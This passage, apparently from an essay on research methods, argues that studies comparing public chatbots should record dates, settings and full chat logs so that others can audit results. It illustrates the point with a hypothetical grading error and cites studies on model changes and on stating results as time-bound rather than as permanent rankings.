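Some researchers may object that this detail is pointless for chat products. Journals take months to publish a study, and by then the company may have changed the model, the system prompt and the meaning of "High". Nobody can repeat the test exactly, however well the testers described it.

The objection is right that no methods statement can make an exact repeat possible for X and Y. Park and colleagues note that chatbots' hidden features can change without notice. They ask researchers who run open models themselves to report more, including the source of the weights and the exact release, because others can then run the same model again.

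But other researchers can still audit the test from the saved chats and settings, without using the products themselves. Suppose the testers report that X got 105 of 126 answers right (83.3%) and Y got 99 (78.6%). A reader finds in the chats that the graders marked eight of Y's correct answers wrong because the distances were in miles and the answer key used kilometres. Correcting this raises Y's score to 107 (84.9%) and puts it ahead of X by less than two points, which is too small a lead to rank the products on 42 questions.

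Such audits can reveal problems that the copied answers alone might not. When Wang, Ho and Koyejo read some of their participants' shared chats, they found that a few included earlier conversation.

A record of dates and access routes also lets readers apply information that comes out later. Soubh and colleagues dropped their Grok 4 results after Perplexity disclosed its routing fault. If they had published the results earlier and written only "we tested Grok 4", readers couldn't have connected the fault to them. Readers can tell whether OpenAI's mistaken cut to Extended thinking in early 2026 affected a study only if the study gives its dates. About half of the studies in Ko and colleagues' audit did not.

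The International Network recommends keeping full logs, including everything the model received and produced, because average scores aren't enough to check a result. In a chat product, testers can save only what they see, so an audit of their logs can't reveal a hidden system prompt, an unannounced change of model or a stored note that made the answers shorter. The audit also depends on the testers' honesty, since they could leave out inconvenient chats. Numbering the chats in advance makes gaps easier to notice. Testers who use temporary chats have to copy each answer before closing the chat.

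A paper should limit its claims to the period in which the chatbots were tested. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which followed CHART, describes its findings as outputs from a defined period rather than permanent rankings of the models behind the chatbots. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* put 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis to five chatbots over five days, and states that the results don't establish a stable ranking. It recommends that future studies ask questions repeatedly, and either at the same time for every chatbot or in random order.

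Other researchers can also repeat the test a year later, with the same procedure and the same 42 questions, on the current versions of X and Y. If X leads both times by more than chance would explain, its lead has lasted through at least one round of updates. If the order reverses, a detailed methods statement makes it easier to tell whether the products changed or the two teams tested them differently.
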